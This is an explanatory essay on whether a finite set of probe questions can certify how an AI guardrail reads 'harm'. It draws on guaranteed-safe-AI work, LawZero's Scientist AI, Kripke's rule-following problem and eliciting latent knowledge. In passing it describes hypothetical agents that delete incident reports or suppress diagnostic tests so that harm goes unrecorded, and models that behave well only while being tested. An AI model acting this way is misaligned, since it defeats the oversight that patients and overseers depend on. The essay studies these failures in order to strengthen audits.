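# Whether a finite set of test questions can certify how an AI model understands harm

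## What is audited, and what a pass is meant to show

A probe audit tests how an AI model applies a concept, in this case harm. Auditors give the model a fixed list of questions, compare its answers with answers they worked out beforehand, and pass or fail it by a rule they set in advance. In several proposed safety systems, one AI model reviews what another AI system is about to do and blocks the action if harm looks too likely. These systems depend heavily on how the reviewing model applies the word "harm", and a passed audit is meant to give people grounds for relying on that model. Philosophers and statisticians have long asked how good such grounds can be, and designers of AI safety systems now face the same question.

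A hypothetical hospital runs an AI agent, a program that acts on its own instead of only answering questions. The agent books scans, passes medication orders to the pharmacy and sends records to other clinics. Before any action takes effect, a second model, the guardrail, estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if that probability is too high.

An agent's guardrail needs some way to predict what a command might lead to, and to tell which of those outcomes are harms. A list of banned commands is not enough, because the same command can be useful in one case and dangerous in another. Deleting a duplicate line from a patient's record is good housekeeping, but deleting the line that records a penicillin allergy could kill the patient.

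### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalized this division of labour. It describes a family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, that would come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each design has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. Without a world model, engineers can check relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a medication order has a valid format, but not the outcomes they care about, such as whether the patient stops breathing.

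Harm is difficult to define in a formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. Engineers could forbid only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. The word "harm" is also vague, and in some cases people disagree about whether anyone came to harm.

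Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. A natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI is Level 2, and hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties are Level 3. The hospital's guardrail therefore ranks near the bottom. Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where he is scientific director, give the clearest reasons for using a specification at that level anyway.

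### The Scientist AI and its guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to assign probabilities to answers to questions.

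*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the design. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement, written as an ordinary sentence, and a context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is calculated by giving every hypothesis about how the world works a prior probability, then reweighting the hypotheses by how well each explains the data. To keep the Predictor from repeating what people write, LawZero wants the training data to separate claims from facts. LawZero's announcement for general readers, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes this as the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true". In the hospital, a nurse's note that a patient tolerated a drug well would enter the data as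 the fact that a nurse wrote it, and the Predictor would still have to infer whether the patient did tolerate the drug.

Training would never reward the Predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. From this and further assumptions, LawZero derives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Much of the design has not been built yet. For example, the 2026 proposal gives requirements for separating claims from facts, but no finished algorithm. The 2025 plan included fine-tuning an existing language model into a guardrail as a stopgap, so the first guardrails of this kind that anyone audits may well be ordinary language models.

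Guarding other AI systems is one of the main uses that LawZero's *Research* page lists for the Scientist AI. In the 2025 proposal the guardrail works in three steps. It generates plausible interpretations of the safety rule, estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability passes a threshold. The 2026 version works with a harm event H, a statement that names the outcome to prevent, and compares two futures. Write Q for the Predictor's probability and c for the context. The guardrail computes

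$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})\big),$$

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and it withholds the output whenever Δ reaches a threshold α. "Release" and "withhold" refer here to the Predictor's own answers. For an agent's actions, Bengio and colleagues note, the comparison needs some conservative default, which in the hospital could be leaving the order for a pharmacist.

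Because Δ is measured in log-odds, the same small increase in percentage points produces a larger Δ when the initial risk is near zero than when it is moderate. Suppose a medication order would raise one patient's risk of harm from 1% to 3%, and a similar order would raise a much sicker patient's risk from 40% to 42%. Δ is about 1.1 for the healthier patient and about 0.08 for the sicker one. With α at 0.5, the guardrail blocks only the order for the healthier patient, which is debatable. The calculation also assumes that Q(H) is the probability of the right event.

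### Why H is in ordinary language

Deciding what counts as unacceptable harm is a value judgement, so Bengio and colleagues leave it to human designers, who may write H in plain words. The hospital's H could be "A patient of this hospital comes to harm because of the action."

One advantage of using the word "harm" is that it covers cases nobody has listed. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that it seems impossible to state formally the difference between right and wrong behaviour without enumerating every case, and they compared the problem to drafting laws without loopholes. If the hospital replaced "harm" with something measurable, such as a dose above the approved maximum, that measure would tend to stop tracking harm once a capable system optimised for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. An agent under pressure to free up beds could stay within every dose limit and still send people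 home too early, which the word "harm" covers.

Ordinary language also lets the system assign probability to more than one reading of the word "harm". A reading is a complete way of applying the word to every possible situation, tested or not. One reading counts only bodily injury as harm, while another also counts loss of privacy. Suppose the Predictor puts 90% of its probability on the bodily reading and 10% on the wider one, and the agent is about to send a patient's psychiatric record to his employer. The estimated probability of harm is about 10%, which is too high for a cautious hospital to allow the action. If the Predictor instead puts 99.99% on the bodily reading, the estimate drops to about one in ten thousand and the agent sends the record.

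The model can be uncertain about the meaning of H as long as it doesn't confidently misread it. LawZero calls the required property semantic coverage, which means that the model never confidently rules out the intended reading unless the data logically require it.

When "harm" is defined by an English sentence and a neural network, nobody can look up where its boundary lies, and people have to find it by experimenting on the trained model. With a formal specification, two engineers could compute whether a given state violates it and get the same answer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, listed how to turn a natural-language rule into something with well-defined probabilities among their open questions, and considered it impractical to have people label enough examples by hand. In the 2026 paper, semantic coverage is an assumption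 supported by informal arguments. A probe audit is one way to test it. Bengio and colleagues recommend such testing in any real implementation, for instance by checking that answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated, or by comparing pairs of questions that differ in one small respect.

### Probes and answer keys

A probe is one test question about how the model applies the concept. One probe for the hospital is "The agent moved a patient's scan back three weeks, and in that time her tumour spread beyond treatment. Did she come to harm because of the action?" The auditors mark the model's reply against the intended answer in the answer key, which here is "yes".

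Many probes have to describe things that never happened, because hospitals will not injure patients to create test cases. A counterfactual query asks what would follow if things were otherwise: "Suppose the agent had sent this man's psychiatric record to his employer. Would he have come to harm?" The Scientist AI proposal also uses counterfactual queries to keep a forecast from influencing the event it predicts, by asking for the forecast on the supposition that nobody will ever see it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a supposition x can contradict what the model has learned. The conditional probability is P(x and y)/P(x), so P(x) is then zero and any answer is formally acceptable. If an auditor's scenarios are too bizarre, the answers may therefore be arbitrary and useless for grading the model.

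### Four ways to fail

The 2024 paper contains a formula that helps to separate the things that can go wrong. In a simple setting, where an action a in state s leads to some next state s′, the probability of harm is

$$P(H \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, P_{\text{harm}}(H \mid s').$$

One factor predicts what will happen, and the other classifies it as harmful or not. Suppose moving the scan carries a true 10% risk that the tumour will be diagnosed too late to treat, and the guardrail blocks any action with a risk of harm above 5%. A model that predicts the 10% correctly but doesn't count a late diagnosis as harm returns 0%. A model that counts it as harm but gives it only a 1% probability returns 1%. Both models let the action through, but the first needs a better classification of harm and the second needs better predictions.

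In an *omission*, the wording of H leaves out something people care about. Suppose the agent orders the entire regional stock of O-negative blood, and a patient at another hospital dies because none is left. H covers only patients of this hospital, so a model that applies it faithfully will answer "no harm". Auditors can catch this only if they think of a probe about other hospitals and base the answer key on what the hospital meant to prevent. If they mark answers by the letter of H, they will mark "no harm" as correct. Fixing an omission requires rewriting H, but the model can stay as it is.

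A *misreading* occurs when the wording is fine but the model applies it differently from what people meant, as with the model that ignores late diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which one theory tracks whether harm has occurred and a rival tracks whether harm was recorded. No observation can distinguish the two while the recording system works, but a probe question might, such as "A patient died of an overdose and the agent deleted the incident report. Did the patient come to harm?" Probe audits are meant to detect misreading, and they test for it most cleanly when the question states the outcome. If the question gives only the action, the model must also predict the outcome, and errors in prediction can cancel errors in reading. For example, a model that ignores late diagnosis but greatly overestimates the risk of falling on the way to the scanner might return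 the right answer about the postponed scan.

In a *misprediction*, the model applies "harm" as intended but gets the consequences wrong, perhaps because it lacks data on how two drugs interact. The hospital then needs records of what happened to patients, because an answer key about the meaning of a word doesn't help. LawZero's safety argument also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

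*Divergence between test and use* occurs when the model's answers to probes differ from the estimates it produces in operation. This can have innocent causes. A probe may present the facts in three tidy sentences, while the live guardrail may have to find them in a long activity log. The Scientist AI can also answer either directly or by averaging over explanations it samples, and audit results for one method may not hold for the other. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, raised the more worrying possibility that AI systems recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The audit transcript contains only test answers, so detecting divergence requires comparing them with estimates from live operation.

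### What it would take to certify

Certifying the guardrail's reading of "harm" means establishing, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions, a bound on error that covers untested situations. For the hospital, the certificate might read: "With 95% confidence, and provided next year's actions come from the same mix as the probes, the model misclassifies fewer than one situation in a hundred." The confidence level, the assumption and the error bound are all necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This supports a claim about the car's failure rate on similar roads, but the claim may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

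People often report an audit in weaker terms, the weakest being that it found no fault. That claim covers only the listed probes on the day of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

A stronger claim is that a pass is some evidence that the model has the correct reading of harm. The strength of that evidence depends on the rival explanation. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of the correct reading against a rival by P(pass | correct)/P(pass | rival). Suppose the audit has 400 yes-or-no probes, requires a perfect score, and includes nothing about privacy. A model that guesses at random passes with probability 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰, so a pass almost rules out guessing. But a model that reads harm as bodily injury is exactly as likely to pass as one with the intended reading,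 so the ratio is 1 and the pass is no evidence about which of the two the hospital has.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking them up in an enormous table of unknown origin. It gets 120 test cases right. He argues that this shows only that the program works for those 120 cases. People trust a pocket calculator, he says, only because they have a simple theory of how it works, which the tests then confirm. He thinks neural networks are in the same position as the table. This goes too far as a general rule. If the testers drew their 120 cases at random from the multiplications the program will later perform, they can bound its error rate on those multiplications without knowing how it works. But he is right that the successes alone aren't enough. To connect the tested cases to the untested ones, testers need either a theory of the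 program or a fact about how they chose the cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A standardised set of tests is at Level 2, and they hold that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, where the verifier must at least give a figure for how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked. To get around the weakness of testing, Bengio proposes that a guardrail assess every action an AI system takes, instead of relying on spot checks of the system. This helps with the hospital's agent, because each of its orders now gets its own estimate. But a probe audit of how the guardrail interprets "harm" is still a set of spot checks.

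## Whether finitely many answers can fix what a model means by harm

However many probes the hospital's auditors write, they get only finitely many answers. A reading of "harm" covers every possible situation, so those answers leave most of any reading unchecked. Philosophers call this kind of problem underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses and does not establish which is correct.

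The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An audit records finitely many answers.
2. For any finite list of answers, many readings agree with the whole list and differ somewhere else.
3. So the answers alone do not single out one reading.

The claim that rival readings can fit the same finite audit follows from counting. Suppose the auditors could sort everything that might happen in the hospital into 1,000 kinds of situation, and that a reading gives a yes or a no for each kind. An audit that covers 400 kinds leaves 600 open, so 2⁶⁰⁰ readings fit a perfect score, and only one of them is the intended one. The count shrinks, and a finite test can be complete, if the auditors can test every kind of situation or already know that the model's reading belongs to some limited family.

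Most of the dispute is about the word "alone" in the conclusion. People who resist the argument usually appeal to something besides the answers, such as a preference for simple readings or facts about how the model learned the word "harm".

### Quus, grue and quarm

The best-known version of the argument is about addition. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

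$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits quus and plus equally well, so going on as before might mean answering 5.

Kripke called this suggestion "absolutely wild", but he thought that if it is false, some fact must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the candidate facts he considered and rejected. One is that she learned a general rule and not just a list of sums. But the rule is stated in words, and the sceptic can give those words deviant readings too. An auditor who asks the model to define "harm" has the same problem. If the model replies that harm is whatever leaves a patient worse off, the hospital has one more answer but still needs to find out how the model applies "worse off".

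In Nelson Goodman's example, an object is "grue" if it is green before some time t and blue thereafter. Until t, every observation of a green emerald fits "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green", although the two hypotheses predict different colours later.

One can easily build a reading of "harm" on this pattern. Suppose none of the 400 probes concerns a patient who takes more than twelve medicines. Call a situation *quarm* if the patient takes at most twelve medicines and comes to harm. A model that reads "harm" as quarm answers all 400 probes correctly but lets the agent do anything to a patient on thirteen medicines. A version modelled on grue would agree with "harm" until the end of 2027 and cover only bodily injury afterwards.

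Auditors can test for either of these readings once they have thought of it. They can add a question about a patient on thirteen medicines, or put a date in 2028 in the prompt, since a neural network normally gets the date only from its input. But another reading puts the threshold at fourteen, another puts the switch in 2029, and so on.

Kripke's sceptic argues for a stronger conclusion than auditors need to worry about. He grants the speaker perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour, and still claims that no fact settles what she meant. For a trained model with fixed weights and settings, there is a fact about what it would output for each possible input. The auditors' problem is that they have seen only 400 of those outputs.

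Some philosophers hold that meaning consists in tendencies to respond in certain ways, a view called dispositionalism. One standard objection is that this view cannot account for mistakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her tendencies fix what she means, she has correctly calculated some function other than addition, which seems wrong. A guardrail that ignores injuries to patients on thirteen medicines raises the same puzzle, because it might misunderstand "harm" or understand it and make a mistake. The hospital doesn't need to know which, at least until it wants to repair the model, because the patient suffers the same injury in both cases.

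Neural networks sometimes behave a little like someone who quadds. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's challenge to the evaluation of language models. They argue that a good score on a fixed set of questions does not establish that a model has learned the underlying rule, even if the questions are unfamiliar, because the set is still finite. In their arithmetic tests, models were nearly perfect on numbers up to the length used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The training length was thus the equivalent of 57 in Kripke's example. The researchers also tried six published methods for extending the range, and several helped, but none prevented the collapse.

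In another of their experiments, models received an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out every step as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35 digits, it got 39 sums right.

The models in these experiments are open ones from 2024 and 2025, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the failure rates are out of date. The 24 out of 90 is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because a model that reaches the right sum by another route may still be computing addition, and what matters for a reading is the answers. The drop on longer numbers is stronger evidence, because there the answers themselves are wrong. Barman and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can form a general rule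 and whether it can apply the rule repeatedly. This makes for a better audit, but the tests are still finite, and a model could pass at 35 digits and fail at 36. They chose arithmetic and geometry because failures can be found by computing the correct answer, as anyone can for the sum of two 35-digit numbers. The hospital can't check answers about harm this way, because it has no procedure for computing them.

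### Harm that nobody recorded

Quarm is hard to take seriously, since nobody would use a word like that. Some rival theories are much more ordinary, such as the one in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, on which H means that someone recorded harm (the recorded-harm theory). The intended theory is that H means harm actually happened (the actual-harm theory). New data, like a passed audit, multiply the odds between the two theories by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. While the recording system works, that ratio is 1, so a learner that starts at 50:50 is still at 50:50 after a million such cases.

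The same paper contains a theorem that, given enough independent samples from the true process, the posterior settles on the true theory. The theorem assumes that no two theories predict the same distribution of data, so it doesn't cover these two, which predict the same distribution for as long as the records are accurate.

Suppose a patient dies of an overdose and the agent deletes the incident report. A coroner investigates, and the case enters the training data with the correct label, "harm". Say that label had a probability of 99% under the actual-harm theory and 1% under the recorded-harm theory. This one case moves the odds from 50:50 to 99:1. The million earlier cases don't slow this change, because they fit both theories equally well.

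This result depends on the label coming from the coroner. If it comes from the hospital's incident database instead, it will be "no harm", as the recorded-harm theory predicted, and the odds will move to 99 to 1 in favour of recorded harm. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues do not expect the actual-harm theory to prevail naturally. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the prior favoured recorded harm by 1,000 to 1, one correct label would still leave it ahead by about 10 to 1, and a second, independent case would be needed to make actual harm the more probable theory.

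So far, the problem has been how a learner can work out from data which reading to adopt. An auditor instead has to find out which reading a finished model already has. This is easier in one way, because the auditor can ask about an overdose whose report the agent deleted, while the learner has to wait until a recording fails and somebody labels the case correctly. A model that has settled on recorded harm will put the probability of harm near zero. A model that is still split evenly between the readings will put it near 50%, so the hospital can at least see that the ambiguity is there.

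Auditors are at a disadvantage because they have to think of the right case. The deleted-report probe also has a weakness, because its text states that the patient died of an overdose. A model that takes "harm" to mean "the text reports an injury" would also pass, then fail on a live activity log that contains no such statement. To rule that out, auditors need probes in which the model has to infer the death, perhaps from the pharmacy's stock levels and an empty bed, but these bring prediction errors back into the test.

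A guardrail model that equates harm with recorded harm could often fail in practice, even though hospital records are mostly accurate, because it approves an agent's harmful action whenever the harm will stay out of the records. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent could try to reach exactly the states where this happens. A mismatch that comes up once in ten thousand ordinary cases could then come up every day.

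### What a human judge would say

One good probe can expose a model that takes "harm" to mean recorded harm. Another rival meaning, known from work on "eliciting latent knowledge", is much harder to expose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on that problem by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2021, and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

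In the report's running example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. One part, the predictor, predicts what will happen and may contain information that the camera doesn't show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is safe. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer it predicts a person watching the video would give.

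ARC's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the entries to a contest for solutions, describes a pair of worlds across which the two reporters behave differently. The diamond is safe in one world, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that it still seems to be there. The observations are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both.

The hospital's equivalent is *judged harm*, which is anything the hospital's reviewers would call harm, seeing what they normally see. Suppose the agent moves patients to a cheaper drug that slowly damages the kidneys, and stops ordering the blood tests that would show the damage. The model may well predict the damage from its knowledge of pharmacology. If it interprets "harm" as judged harm, it will still give a low probability of harm, because the reviewers would see nothing wrong in the chart.

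The deleted-report probe doesn't help here, because any reviewer who read its description would call it harm. In general, auditors can grade a probe only if they know the right answer, and then a simulated judge who knows what they know will also give the right answer. Old cases partly solve this problem. Auditors could find patients whose charts seemed fine at the time but whose kidneys failed two years later, and show the model only the early charts and test results. Provided the early data contained enough to predict the damage, a model that simulates reviewers who see only the early chart will fail this test, but a model that predicts what reviewers will *eventually* say will pass. What reviewers eventually say differs from actual harm only in cases that people never find out about, which no answer key contains.

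Some contest entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening, even when the observations look the same. To use this idea, an auditor would need to look inside the model, since its answers on the probes don't show what information it had.

The Scientist AI addresses the problem more directly by separating claims from facts. Its guardrail uses the sentence "The patient came to harm", not "A reviewer would write that the patient came to harm". But in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio said that this doesn't solve the latent-knowledge problem, because the AI might know things that it doesn't tell. He claims that people can trust the system's confident answers, given enough data and computing power, but should not take an action when the system is unsure whether the action is harmful.

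This would be good enough for safety if the confident answers were about harm. But if the sentence about the patient has come to mean judged harm, the model can be confident that the kidney drug is harmless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 proposal that the problem is not fully resolved. A network could hold beliefs in a form that never appears as a sentence.

### Simple readings and natural ones

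People usually object that quus is needlessly complicated, and a Bayesian learner can use a prior that penalizes complexity. A common prior weights each theory in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its description in bits. If the threshold and the exception make quarm's description 20 bits longer than harm's, quarm starts out about a million times less likely. Both readings predict the same answers to the probes, so that ratio stays the same after the model passes.

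That figure is a probability, and the probabilities of rival readings add up. A thousand readings like quarm would together carry about a thousandth of the weight of the intended one. The number of extra bits also depends on the language of description. "Green" looks simpler than "grue" in English, but in a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green thereafter), "green" is more complicated because it has to be defined as grue before t and bleen thereafter. Nobody knows which descriptions are short for a given neural network, so the auditors can't calculate the figure for the model they are testing.

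Kripke objected to the appeal to simplicity on the different ground that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out the simplest explanation of their past sums. That seems right about speakers, but it has little force against auditors, who look at the model from outside and need some basis for inferring how it understands harm.

A bigger worry is that preferring simpler definitions may favour the wrong reading. Recorded harm needs no threshold or exception. In the hospital's data it could be a single field in the incident database, far simpler than any plausible definition of harm. Judged harm requires a model of how reviewers think, but a system that has learned to predict human writing needs one anyway, so this may add little complexity. A preference for simplicity could also make a model too cautious. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories might fit even an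 arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that the things that share them really are alike, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use. Adding is a way of carrying on as before, while quadding, he wrote, is "worse by a disjunction". Lewis thought this was part of what it is for a word to mean something. If he is right, a word that people use as they use "harm" does not mean quarm, rather than merely being unlikely to mean it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions, as Lewis needs it to in order to rule out quus.

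Even if Lewis is right, the hospital gets a guarantee about what the model means by "harm" when it needs one about the model's answers, which can be wrong even if the meaning is right. If the guardrail approves a fatal order for a patient on thirteen medicines, Lewis can say that its word "harm" had the right meaning all along and that it made a mistake. His test also does little to rule out the ordinary rivals, recorded harm and judged harm, because neither adds a disjunction that would make it less natural than harm. All three are far less natural than unit charge, his example of a perfectly natural property.

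The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a related empirical idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In most physical systems, only a small summary of what happens in one place matters far away. For example, a gas affects the next room through its temperature and pressure, not the positions of its individual molecules. Very different learners should therefore arrive at the same summaries, and many human concepts should be among them. Researchers can test this by comparing what different networks learn.

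If harm is a concept of this kind, a capable model very probably has it and has no concept of quarm. But the model will also have concepts of incident reports and of reviewers' opinions, which are at least as useful for predicting what appears in hospital data. The hypothesis therefore supports the claim that the right concept is somewhere in the network, but the auditors need to know whether the guardrail's output depends on that concept.

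### LawZero's semantic anchoring argument

LawZero's argument concerns that link between a sentence and what it stands for. In the Scientist AI, "the patient came to harm" is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the Predictor estimates it because it helps explain what people do observe. Those observations include nurses' notes, relatives' complaints, laboratory measurements, paraphrases and translations of the same claim, and statements that contradict it. The same words also occur inside reported claims, as in "the nurse wrote that the patient came to harm". Bengio and colleagues therefore expect that the most effective way to compress the data is to learn one meaning for the words and use it everywhere, which they call semantic anchoring. A deviant hidden meaning would make the description longer, so it would have to predict something better to make up for the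 extra length. It might fit some of the records, but it should fail to cohere with all the related evidence at once.

They add that facts constrain one another more tightly than claims do. Two nurses can write contradictory notes about whether a patient came to harm, but the patient either did or did not, so a decision about that one variable affects everything connected with it.

This works very well against quarm. People write about patients on thirteen medicines in the same terms as patients on twelve, so the exception takes extra bits to encode without explaining anything.

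It also works well against recorded harm. The two theories in the 50:50 example differ only in which variable the word "harm" names, so the evidence that separates them is evidence about how people use the word. Physical traces outside the incident database, such as a poisoned patient's failing kidneys, don't separate them, because both theories can include the poison and the kidneys. But a sentence like "the hospital harmed dozens of patients and kept no record of it" makes sense if "harm" means actual harm and contradicts itself if it means recorded harm. Ordinary writing is full of such sentences, so a handful of newspaper stories could shift the odds far from 50:50, where a million entries in the hospital's database had left them.

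Ordinary writing also contains sentences like "everyone thought the treatment was safe, but it was killing people". These are evidence against the crude form of judged harm, which defines harm as whatever reviewers say it is at the time, but not against the refined form, which defines it as what people would say if they eventually found out the facts. People who have found out the facts are fairly consistent, and they usually give the same verdict on a paraphrase or a translation. Someone who writes that a particular patient came to harm has normally found out the facts, or believes so. The refined form is wrong only in cases where nobody ever finds out, and the data contain few, if any, reports of such cases that could contradict it.

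Semantic anchoring is one of LawZero's informal arguments for assuming semantic coverage. It gives only a probability that the assumption holds, and nobody has estimated that probability. Bengio said in his talk that he could not completely rule out drift in the meaning of a latent variable, and he suggested tests that compare the variable with a normal language model's output. That comparison should catch quarm, and probably recorded harm. It is less likely to catch judged harm, because normal language models also learn the word from human judgements.

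Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback in case anchoring fails. They argue that a drifted meaning is dangerous only if the resulting errors combine to let a particular harm through, and that such patterns should be rare. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, each with 100 safety-critical turns, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the dangerous direction. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

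They say their theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and errors caused by a misreading of harm clearly are not independent. A guardrail that counts only bodily injury as harm will make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If training produces that misreading one time in a thousand, the probability of all 10,000 errors is at least about one in a thousand.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misreading should clash with the paraphrases and contradictions that the training objective accounts for, and so should be rare among Predictors that fit the objective equally well. But the target of training is the Bayesian posterior. If bad labels have pushed the posterior to 1:99 in favour of recorded harm, a perfectly trained Predictor will have the misreading too. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

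### Correction by a community

Kripke's own answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, is that other people may say Jones means addition by "plus" without finding a fact inside him that makes it true. His answers only have to agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and his mistakes must not be too bizarre. The practice is useful because it lets customers tell a grocer who adds from one who quadds.

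A probe audit is a little like this, since the answer key contains what the community would say. But Barman and colleagues point out that a community can go on correcting a speaker, whereas a model is tested against "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They also note that correction settles which answers are right but doesn't show what in the model produces them.

The hospital could copy more of the practice by having staff review the guardrail's decisions every week and letting them switch it off. This would catch quarm, though perhaps only after the first patient on thirteen medicines has died. Weekly review gives no probability in advance and no guarantee, so the hospital would be trusting the guardrail provisionally, as people trust Jones.

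Weekly reviews will catch a model that reads "harm" as recorded harm only if the staff hear about injuries from somewhere other than the records. They will not catch a model that reads it as judged harm, because that model counts as harm whatever the staff would judge to be harm. A direct test question would not catch it either. If asked, "A drug destroys patients' kidneys and nobody ever notices. Does it harm them?", the model would say yes, because the staff would say yes to that description. It would still approve such a drug, because the staff would never notice the damage.

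## Why harm has no complete answer key

Everyone agrees that a patient on thirteen medicines can come to harm, so auditors who think to ask about such a patient know how to mark the model's response. On many other questions, doctors, patients and philosophers disagree or have no answer, so the auditors have no agreed answer to mark the model against.

Software testers have long faced this difficulty. To check whether a program's output is correct, they need a *test oracle*, such as a table of known results, an older program or an expert. They often don't have one, which is known as the *test oracle problem*. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that people write many programs because they don't know the answer.

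Testers can sometimes check a program without an answer key. If it computes the trillionth digit of pi, they can write another program that uses a different method and compare the results. They can also check whether a program's answers agree with one another, although this doesn't show which answers are right. The definition of pi determines the digit, so the only difficulty is computing it. If two clinicians disagree about whether an early discharge harmed a patient, a third clinician just adds another opinion. The hospital would need a definition of harm to work out who is right.

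### Worse off than what?

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of harm. Many start from the idea, which *A Simple Analysis of Harm* calls attractive, that to harm someone is to have a negative influence on her well-being. These accounts differ in what they compare her well-being with.

The most widely accepted account, the counterfactual comparative account, compares how someone fares with how she would have fared otherwise. In the version that Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The temporal account compares how she fares with how she fared before. A standard objection is that this makes a drug that slows an incurable disease harmful, because the patient gets worse while taking it. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) answers such objections and argues that the temporal account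 is more plausible than the counterfactual one, though she ultimately adopts a hybrid of her own. In the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version of a non-comparative account, you harm someone if you cause him pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death.

Suppose the hospital's agent orders an overdose that permanently damages a patient's liver, but a faulty pump would have given her the same overdose a minute later. Philosophers call this preemption. In another case, the agent has a free place on a fitness course that would have benefited a healthy patient, but gives it to nobody. In a third, it orders penicillin without checking for allergies, which exposes a patient to a 10% risk of a severe reaction, but he turns out to be fine. In a fourth, it overcharges a millionaire by $10,000.

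| Account of harm | Overdose that was coming anyway | Fitness course withheld | Risk without injury | Millionaire overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off than otherwise | No harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Worse off than before | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| In a bad state | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |

Most people would say that the overdose harmed the patient and that withholding the course did not, so the counterfactual account gets both cases wrong. The bad-state account has trouble with the millionaire, who still has plenty of money.

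All three accounts agree that the penicillin did not harm him, unless exposure to a risk is itself a loss of well-being, as some philosophers think. But a guardrail that blocks anything with more than a 5% risk should still have stopped the order. An answer key that treats "Did he come to harm?" and "Should the guardrail have blocked this?" as the same question would therefore mark a good model wrong.

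The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks the problems with preemption and withheld benefits are serious enough to justify abandoning the concept of harm. He calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions, in a passage quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Other philosophers are still arguing with him. *Harm* (Rabenberg, 2015) also rejects several existing accounts but makes a modest case for a new one. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) takes up Bradley's scepticism again.

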